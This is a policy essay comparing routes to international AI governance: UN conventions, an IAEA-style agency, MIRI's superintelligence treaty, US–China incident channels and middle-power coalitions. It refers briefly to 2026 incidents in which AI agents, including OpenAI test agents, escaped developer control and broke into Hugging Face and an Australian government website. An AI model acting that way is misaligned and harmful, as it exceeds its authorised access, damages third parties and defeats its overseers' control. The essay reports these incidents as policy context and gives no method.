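A framework convention sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which each party can accept or refuse. The ozone treaties worked this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little beyond research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added cuts in production of ozone-depleting chemicals two and a half years later.

In May 2025 a panel of experts proposed a framework convention on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired the panel, and Bengio was a member. Their report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, was written for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents with no formal power over the UN. The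 convention would sort AGI systems into tiers of risk. Standards and licences would govern the lower tiers, while states could develop riskier systems only in joint research facilities, with agreed red lines on development. The panel also recommended a special session of the Assembly on AGI, a global observatory to track progress, a certification system, and a study of whether to create a UN agency.

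At first, the convention would require little of the United States beyond ratification, attendance at conferences, regular reports and a share of the costs. The hard decisions would come with the protocols. The Senate approved the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992, for example, but the United States signed and never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed. In January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from the convention itself.

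Kratsios's warning about "drift" towards global governance also applies most strongly to a framework convention, because its purpose is to turn general aims into stricter rules. Its defenders can answer that a protocol does not bind a state that refuses to ratify it. An administration that wanted some influence over the rules without accepting them in advance could find this attractive, but one that rejects "any form of globalist regulation" probably would not.

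### An agency like the IAEA

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the General Assembly in 1953, when the United States led the world in nuclear technology. Under the agency's original bargain, countries with the technology would share it for peaceful purposes, and inspectors would check the recipients, not the suppliers. People who propose an IAEA for AI usually imagine inspectors in the developers' data centres, which would mean checking the suppliers.

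An AI agency on that pattern would check how importers use American chips but would not inspect American laboratories. The Trump administration, which wants to export American chips and models, might see some merit in this. But the Call's signatories are worried about the laboratories. An agency that met their concerns would have to test the models those laboratories build, so the United States would have to admit outside evaluators, pay a large share of the budget and report incidents that its companies might prefer to keep quiet. Inspectors would also need a way to check models and chips without exposing secrets, which is a hard technical problem.

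In 2024, the UN's advisory body considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided against recommending one at that stage. It added that states might need such an institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. By September 2026, leaders from 20 countries were willing to explore the idea.

### A narrow ban

Amodei's suggested ban on AI-made biological weapons would require the least of the United States, because the country is already a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids developing such weapons by any means. A new agreement would be worth having only if it added something, such as a requirement that governments make developers test whether their models can help people make biological weapons and block that help. The companies that signed the White House Accord have already promised controls on biological risks, but only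 voluntarily.

Trump has come closer to this idea than to any of the others. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, he promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. So a narrow agreement on biological weapons would hardly contradict his policy.

The convention, however, has no inspectors. Its parties spent years negotiating a protocol to add them, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger biodefence and commercial secrets. A ban on AI-made weapons could have the same weakness. It would also do nothing about an agent that escapes its developer's control, the danger that alarmed the Call's signatories.

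### A treaty limiting superintelligence

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. MIRI uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of an AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty.

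Under the draft, parties would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit, so the ban would cover every new frontier model. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The parties would also prohibit research aimed at superintelligence, including work on more efficient training methods, because better methods would let developers build dangerous systems without exceeding the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

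Under MIRI's plan, the United States would have to end a race that Trump says it is winning and let foreign monitors track American chips. It would have to take nearly every step of participation at once, including inspection. MIRI admits that the political will does not exist. The plan also depends less on the UN than the other designs do, since the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would then join.

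Supporters choose between these designs partly according to how likely they think loss of control is. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone has good reason to regard a reporting duty or a ban on biological weapons as far too weak. People who consider that outcome remote would think MIRI's treaty gives up enormous benefits for very little and gives governments intrusive powers over computing and research.

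### Access and safety

China's stated policy is that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and affirmed every country's equal right to develop the technology. China then led the Assembly's resolution of July 2024 on AI capacity-building, which about 140 countries backed. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, reports that China's "Xiong'an Vision" of October 2026 again advocates UN-centred regulation, along with more open-source cooperation for developing countries. Mills thinks Beijing is using the exclusion of the 118 states to win support for its own model.

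These Chinese proposals offer poorer countries training, technical resources and a voice in making the rules, but Beijing has been much less specific about the limits it would accept on its own developers. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary from India, describes China as content with the "high ground on governance rhetoric while conceding nothing on capability". China did not sign the Call either, although the Call proposes the kind of institution Xi had said the UN should discuss. China also has its own project, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which India has stayed out of because the two countries distrust each other.

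Russia supports the UN's role in civilian AI. In December 2025 its Foreign Ministry held a meeting on promoting "Russian approaches" to AI, with special attention to the Panel and the Dialogue, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). In November 2026 Russia took its draft resolution to the Assembly's Second Committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors.

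The 13-paragraph draft affirms the UN's role in discussing AI outside the military field, and calls for wider access for developing countries and respect for human rights. It also opposes a monopoly on AI by a handful of companies and states. Western countries particularly resisted this point, according to CNews. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, described the draft as depoliticised, but the state outlet that interviewed him used the headline *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (Sputnik, 2026).

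Russia's enthusiasm does not extend to weapons. In 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a text on the risks of putting AI into the command systems of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to nine, according to the United Nations. Russia, France and North Korea were among those that voted against it.

The Second Committee approved Russia's draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, according to 72news.ru. Reports differ on whether there were 47 or 42 abstentions. The higher figure is probably more reliable, because EconoTimes attributes its figures to the UN's press release, while the Russian reports rely on news agencies. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the draft, among them Egypt, Iran and Qatar. Mexico also voted yes, but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

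Not all 57 opponents of the draft oppose UN governance. Norway voted against it two months after its prime minister had proposed an international institution. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The leaders of Canada and Australia signed the Call. The European Union objected that Russia was pre-empting a separate UN process and that the draft departed from an earlier commitment.

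Its complaint makes more sense in light of the compromise that created the Panel and the Dialogue in 2025. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* shows how negotiators weakened the planned outcome. One draft called for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and the next for a declaration negotiated between governments. Under the final text, the Dialogue's co-chairs will only seek "common understandings" in 2027. Some of those voting against Russia were therefore probably protecting a UN process they hoped to use themselves.

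The split matters for American participation. A text needs the votes of developing countries to pass the Assembly comfortably, and many of them will want money, technology or an end to restrictions on chip exports in return. The Call offers every region access to expertise and evaluation in an attempt to narrow the split, which may have helped it win signatures from Kenya and South Africa. If supporters also promised advanced chips, they would gain votes in the Assembly but make American support even less likely.

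### Is the UN too slow?

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticised the Call on its launch day because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The UN's record on AI supports his criticism. Guterres announced an advisory body in October 2023, but the Panel was not appointed until February 2026, 28 months later. The Panel writes reports, and an inspectorate would be much harder to set up.

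The UN can be faster when the major powers want the same thing. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments used the IAEA to negotiate a convention requiring states to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. They adopted it in September, and it entered into force in October. The United States signed it immediately and ratified it two years later. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges every state to make financing terrorism a crime.

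These cases suggest that the UN's slowness on AI comes largely from disagreement between its members. The United States and China would disagree in any other forum, although two governments can usually agree on a text more quickly than 193. Speed also depends on the regime's design. A duty to warn other states about an escaped agent could probably follow the Chernobyl model, because it would require neither new inspectors nor agreement on what AI companies may build. An agency would take much longer. The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower's speech but did not begin its present system of comprehensive inspections until the 1970s.

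Spielkamp would instead have the European Union and the United States enforce existing laws, including those on hacking, against the developers. They could do this during treaty talks, so his argument is a good reason not to wait for a treaty but a weaker reason not to negotiate one. However, governments might use the talks as an excuse for doing nothing at home, and the Call would not prevent this because it sets no deadlines.

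The Chernobyl precedent is less reassuring for people who fear losing control of superintelligence. Governments acted quickly in 1986 because the accident had frightened them, and they still had time to prepare for the next one. If the first serious loss of control were irreversible, even a quick UN response after it would come too late.

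## The case for a US–China agreement first

The disagreement between the United States and China is the most important of those slowing the UN's work on AI. Some strategists argue that the two governments must reach an understanding before anyone drafts a global treaty, because a rule that either rejected would miss many of the most capable models. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024. Both governments have endorsed, in writing, human control of nuclear weapons, and they have agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. These commitments do not limit what developers in either country may build.

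### Why start with two countries

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They expected calls for a pause or a global regulator to fail, as early plans for international control of nuclear weapons had, because leading states would not give up that much sovereignty. But they thought the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had a short time to agree on limits for the most dangerous uses. They wanted President Biden and President Xi to discuss the risks in person and then appoint American and Chinese scientists to advise them. Formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI programmes would come later and lead to an agency comparable to the IAEA. Many supporters of a UN regime wanted much the same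 institution, but Kissinger and Allison disagreed with them about how to create it.

Two governments can negotiate more simply than 193. They do not need to win over developing countries with promises of chips or training. Each can also respond directly if the other breaks its word. If China stopped reporting incidents, for example, the United States could stop too. This works only if each side can detect a breach.

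Bilateral talks can also be kept secret. A government that discovers a serious flaw in its safeguards might warn one rival privately but would be reluctant to tell the whole UN. Private talks can also cover military AI, which the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have to avoid. A bilateral agreement need not create an outside body with power over Washington. Trump rejects "globalist regulation", but in 2026 he and Xi set up joint boards on trade and investment.

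Later proposals also put a US–China agreement first. In September 2025 the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, working with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, proposed that the two countries develop a common "trust adjudicator", software inside AI systems that would check the systems' actions against laws and ethical norms. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 starts with the United States and China. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, American lawmakers and AI executives urged Trump to seek a safety framework with him, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

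All these plans are weakest at the step from two countries to many. The Trump administration has never described its talks with Beijing as preparation for a UN regime, and it may well prefer them as a substitute for one. China says it wants the UN at the centre, but it could be satisfied with a private arrangement that treats it as America's equal.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology and called the UN the main channel for governance. Neither country took on any obligations at the meeting. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports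 that the officials probably did not discuss decisions about nuclear weapons.

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed nuclear weapons and military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for "prudent and responsible" development of military AI. China's official summary confirms the statement on nuclear weapons. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024), China had never said this before. In the same piece, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, calls it an important first step.

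However, the statement concerns only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not mention the AI systems that might detect an apparent attack or advise a leader how to respond, so either government could put AI into its early-warning network without contradicting it. The statement also affirms a "need" rather than committing either government to do anything, and it provides no way to check what they do.

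### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The Trump administration began discussing an AI channel with China before the president visited Beijing in May 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026) calls this a "dramatic reversal" and attributes it to alarm about recent advances in AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology. Press reports and later remarks are the only sources for what the two leaders said about AI that month.

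Officials then planned talks for September, the first on AI under Trump. Asia Times (2026) said they would probably cover the risks of frontier models and intellectual property protection. It also reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

On 21 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had talked in New York for about eight hours, The Tribune reports. Bessent said they had discussed out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to the news site Arab48. But on the day of the summit Trump posted that he had no wish to change how AI was handled and that China felt the same, the Los Angeles Times reports. Xi said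 both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Both governments published the result in nearly identical words. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, lists the same two commitments but replaces "AI" with "SI" and claims that the leaders agreed to use the new term. China's list uses "AI" and does not mention such an agreement. China also promised the next exchange "in" November, while the White House promised it "by" November.

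This is the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI. They must hold an exchange and set up a channel, but they do not have to tell each other anything through it. The announcement gives no starting date, as InfoCom noted, and does not name the offices that will run the channel. China's list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

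The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the November date to mean the next meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the two governments could say they had kept their promise without any specialists meeting to discuss AI.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to China's official account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen coordination, prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not present this as an agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

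Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The White House's Rapid Response 47 account on X posted the clip, so there is no doubt that he said it. It is less clear what the presidents agreed, because according to VOA, no written statement from the talks included the understanding.

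Bessent also gave two versions of the promise. The one quoted above requires a person to take part in every military decision made with AI. Taken literally, that could rule out the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, which can fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Later in the interview he said only that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). This version would allow a general to order an offensive and leave drones to choose all the targets.

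The difference matters because both armed forces want to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military hopes AI will let it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions people must make. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. What Bessent reported does not require either country to change any weapon or order.

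Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to China's government, reports that Trump told a White House press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails" at the meeting. Trump also told Aishah Hasnie of Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work together on "reasonable regulations", though not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He did not describe any of these regulations.

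This was still a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI alone. It is consistent with his opposition to "globalist regulation", since each country could write and enforce its own rules after comparing them with the other's. But one president's description of a private conversation is weak evidence that such rules are coming.

### The chip restrictions of the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best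 option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the curbs, sat beside Trump at the talks.

Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that competition had "nothing to do" with keeping people in charge of military operations, and he has a point. Neither America nor China would gain from a war started by a software error. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles while each was trying to build better ones.

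The chip restrictions would be a bigger obstacle to limits on the technology itself. If both countries froze the size of their training runs, China would be accepting a permanent disadvantage in chips as well as a cap on its models, so it would probably ask the United States to lift the restrictions in return. Washington would be reluctant to agree because it regards its lead as a defence. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models were "dangerous" and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to protect the country from them.

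The two governments also struggle to make agreements last. China offered to extend a truce on rare earths, metals used in many electronics and weapons, to the end of Trump's term, but mutual distrust sank the offer, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi meet at moment of global consequence* (2026). Their truce on trade expires in January 2027. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". An understanding that depends on the two men may not survive Trump's departure from office in January 2029.

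### The objection to a duopoly

A serious AI accident could harm countries that have no part in a US–China agreement to prevent one. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, complains that the two powers have "built a private room for themselves" and warns that they could later present their definitions to everyone else as settled.

The incidents of summer 2026 support the complaint. Australia would not have learned about the OpenAI agent in its government website from a working channel between Washington and Beijing, and such a channel would not have helped Hugging Face.

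A duopoly could also write rules that suit its own companies. The two governments might, for example, agree to deny other countries the most capable models and justify this as non-proliferation. Such collusion seems fairly unlikely at present. The two governments disagree about open-source models, data and export controls, and The Tribune itself expects their competition for customers to give countries like India some leverage.

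People who want a bilateral agreement first can reply that other countries are no better protected if the two powers have no agreement. A deal that made both powers safer would also protect Australia from some accidents, even though Australia had no vote on it. This is a good argument for a bilateral deal as a first step, but a permanent one would leave most of the world dependent on the goodwill of two governments and could not cover dangerous models run elsewhere.

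### What counts as an incident

The Tribune compares the new channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has defined an AI incident. In 1971 the Americans and Soviets agreed in writing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that could lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

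An equivalent definition for AI would be harder to write. "Incident" could mean an agent that escapes from a laboratory, a criminal attack using a commercial model, the theft of a model's weights, or a military system that malfunctions near a border. A definition limited to attacks on the other country's government would exclude the breach of Hugging Face, a private company. But Beijing would surely have wanted to know that American agents capable of such an attack were loose on the internet.

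Another problem is that American officials could use the channel mainly to assign blame. Bessent attributes AI-based attacks to Chinese models in general, and Chinese officials would have little reason to reply with anything useful if they mostly heard that accusation.

Each government also needs to know about an incident before it can report it. Under the White House Accord, auditors report their findings to company boards, so the United States could promise China prompt notice of incidents only if American companies told their government promptly.

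Aalok Mehta, an AI specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. He had reason to be cautious, since China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

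### Promises without verification

None of the understandings reached since 2024 lets one country check what the other is doing. This matters less for promises whose breach would be noticed anyway. If China learned from the news that an American AI agent had attacked one of its hospitals, it would know that nobody had used the channel. But outsiders can hardly check whether a person really controls a weapon, because an army could change the software overnight, and an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds looks much like one who thinks about each.

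Trump has so far ruled out the openness that checking compliance would require. After the September summit, he said the United States led China by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Zhang Yun, a professor at Nanjing University, told American public radio that China was interested in safety measures but that the two countries distrusted each other's proposed solutions.

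Modest agreements can still be worth making without verification. A country that warns its rival about an escaped agent gives away little and may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Limits on training need verification, because a government that secretly broke them might gain a decisive advantage. The bilateral route therefore makes communication easier to agree on, but it has the same inspection problem as the UN proposals.

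### Signs that talks are turning into rules

More summits and warmer statements would show little, since Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without defining an incident. There are better signs to look for:

- The two governments publish a single text on military AI, in English and Chinese, which says what decisions a person must make.
- They name the offices that run the incident channel, test it regularly, and set a deadline for reporting listed events.
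- Each makes the agreement binding at home, through military orders and a legal duty on developers to report incidents to their own government. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to protect human accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.
- One government reports an incident that embarrasses it, before the other finds out.
- The channel keeps working through a dispute over chips or Taiwan, and after a change of president.

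The agreement's legal form would also affect how much other governments could learn about it. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which then publishes them. If the United States and China registered an agreement on AI, other governments could read its terms and ask to join it or copy it. With a private understanding, they would have to rely on what the two governments chose to say about it.

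## The case for going ahead without the United States

If other countries wait for an American president willing to join a regime, they will probably wait until at least January 2029. Based on the Scientific Panel's figures, AI agents will likely be far more capable by then. Some governments and researchers therefore want other states to agree on rules now and let the United States join later. Proposals range from shared tests to measures that would, as a final step, impose an economic blockade on any country, including the United States, that kept trying to build superintelligence.

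Most of the states concerned are middle powers, which have some influence over AI policy or supply chains but no developers on the American or Chinese scale. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not settled on a definition of the category. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries to work together against coercion by great powers, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In February, Mint's commentary *With China and the US locked in an AI race* argued that Washington and Beijing could each use the other's acceleration as an excuse not to slow down, so somebody else had to start.

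### From shared tests to a treaty

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in autumn 2026 under which they will work on compatible security standards, exchange sensitive information through intelligence channels and explore joint evaluations of models, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The partnership does not require developers to do anything.

In an essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest adding a penalty by having countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. They would like these countries to agree on red lines for AI development in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

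*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* sets out the most detailed plan for a treaty. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union and India could just about meet both conditions on their own. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in its research, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then sanctions and embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.

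The plan's weakness is that its penalties might come too late. A superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses to get it, and by the plan's own account even full isolation could then fail. The claim to self-defence is also legally doubtful, since Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

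### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek common AI standards (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027 (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four principles: people stay in control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and the public benefits.

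enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a two-stage approach that some in the British government favour. Technical standards would come first, with AI companies largely policing themselves. American companies could adopt these without their government's signature. A formal agreement on regulation would follow, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. Both countries belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so this is only partly a plan for going ahead without them. Britain would have to choose between a weaker agreement and one without the United States.

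Britain has been reluctant to make that choice. It did not sign the Call for Control, and the Armenian news site Mitk reports that Burnham's government worried that signing formal agreements could alienate the White House. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government also wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation. However, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says ministers are considering a legal duty to report serious incidents. Burnham himself told the committee that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards.

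The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press members not to set up new oversight bodies. The presidency's own text, the AI Prosperity Compact, published by the G20 Research Group (2026), is voluntary.

Common standards would also be limited by current science, so a country could require every available test and still admit a dangerous model. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

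### Market access

Most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad, so their governments could make the companies meet conditions before selling to them.

The European Union already regulates AI developers based outside its borders. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

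These rules can change what a company does in California. Building a separate model for Europe would be expensive, so a developer may prefer to take the same precautions everywhere. Even Leicht, who thinks middle powers' pursuit of leverage and global governance is unrealistic, considers wholly separate products infeasible in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He thinks safety advocates in those countries should work on making the use of AI go well at home.

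Developers can also sell to Europe later, or not at all, and Washington can make that decision for them. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A threat to shut out American models is much weaker if European hospitals and companies depend on them and Washington might withhold them anyway. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

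Brookings expects that even a cautious effort by middle powers would provoke an American reaction, perhaps through chip licences, cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or security relationships. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A coalition could agree to share the losses, but the United States could offer each member a private exemption, and the first to accept would gain the most.

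A draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026 shows how this pressure might work. It says that signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was China's AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of American allies. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had sent the letter.

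### Chips

ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and Chatham House calls this a geopolitical bargaining chip for the Netherlands. Taiwan has similar leverage through TSMC, and South Korea supplies much of the memory that advanced processors need. If these countries restricted supplies, American companies could not expand their data centres as fast as they plan to. Chips therefore give the coalition some influence over models that companies train and use only inside the United States.

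Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, conclude that control of such chokepoints would be valuable in almost every future they consider, largely because it could help a country keep its access to the best models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests that allies could use their resources to win a place in an American-led project, though their alternative, a joint project of their own, is not very credible. An essay from the research group Forethought proposes that allies threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead, though it notes that this is far outside current politics. The threat might keep American models available to allies, but carrying it out would accelerate Chinese development and so could make a dangerous race worse.

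A chip embargo on the United States would be very hard to sustain. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources built in California, and American export rules can cover foreign equipment made with American technology. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons. Chips already in data centres would keep working for years. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that even a new measure to limit China's access to chips is meeting opposition in the Netherlands. Losing American customers would cost the Dutch far more. Brookings advises against using positions in the chip supply chain as pressure at all, because it would invite a confrontation. Suppliers might be able to bargain for incident reports or access for testers, but they would be very unlikely to get an end to frontier training.

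### What the coalition cannot reach

The AI Act applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market. It exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, and it largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The EU could require a company to explain how it runs such tests before selling the finished model in Europe, but it could not send inspectors into an American laboratory or stop an experiment there. A company that used its best model only to build better models could avoid most of the EU's rules.

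Foreign testers also depend on American permission. Mitk reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. The British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press, but it still cannot get access to a model that Washington withholds.

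Scher and colleagues at MIRI consider these limits decisive. They describe the United States and China as the countries "whose participation is key to any AI agreement". They are probably right about any agreement to prevent superintelligence, but a coalition without either country could still do useful things, such as exchanging warnings about escaped agents and protecting its members' networks.

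### Would the United States join later?

Supporters of an open seat hope that a successful regime would eventually attract Washington. Past treaties give them limited encouragement.

The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. President Reagan objected to its rules on deep-seabed mining, which gave an international authority control over the minerals and could force companies to transfer technology. In 1983 he announced that the United States would still respect the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, which suited a country with a large navy. Other governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, dropping compulsory technology transfer and guaranteeing the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. The United States still has not ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials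 to speed up mining permits for international waters under American law. The United States has therefore followed most of the convention without joining, but it has resisted the seabed mining authority, the part of the convention most like an international AI agency.

Canada started the negotiations that led to the mine-ban treaty of 1997 outside the UN's disarmament forum, where any state could block progress. The United States joined the final talks but asked for exceptions for the mines defending South Korea and for some mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign. The United States has very rarely used these mines since, and Presidents Obama and Biden restricted their use to the Korean Peninsula. The treaty probably contributed to this restraint, although the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the talks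 began. But the restraint has been fragile. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Members of a coalition can also leave when they feel threatened by a country outside it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the mine-ban treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Finland is one of the two countries behind the Call for Control.

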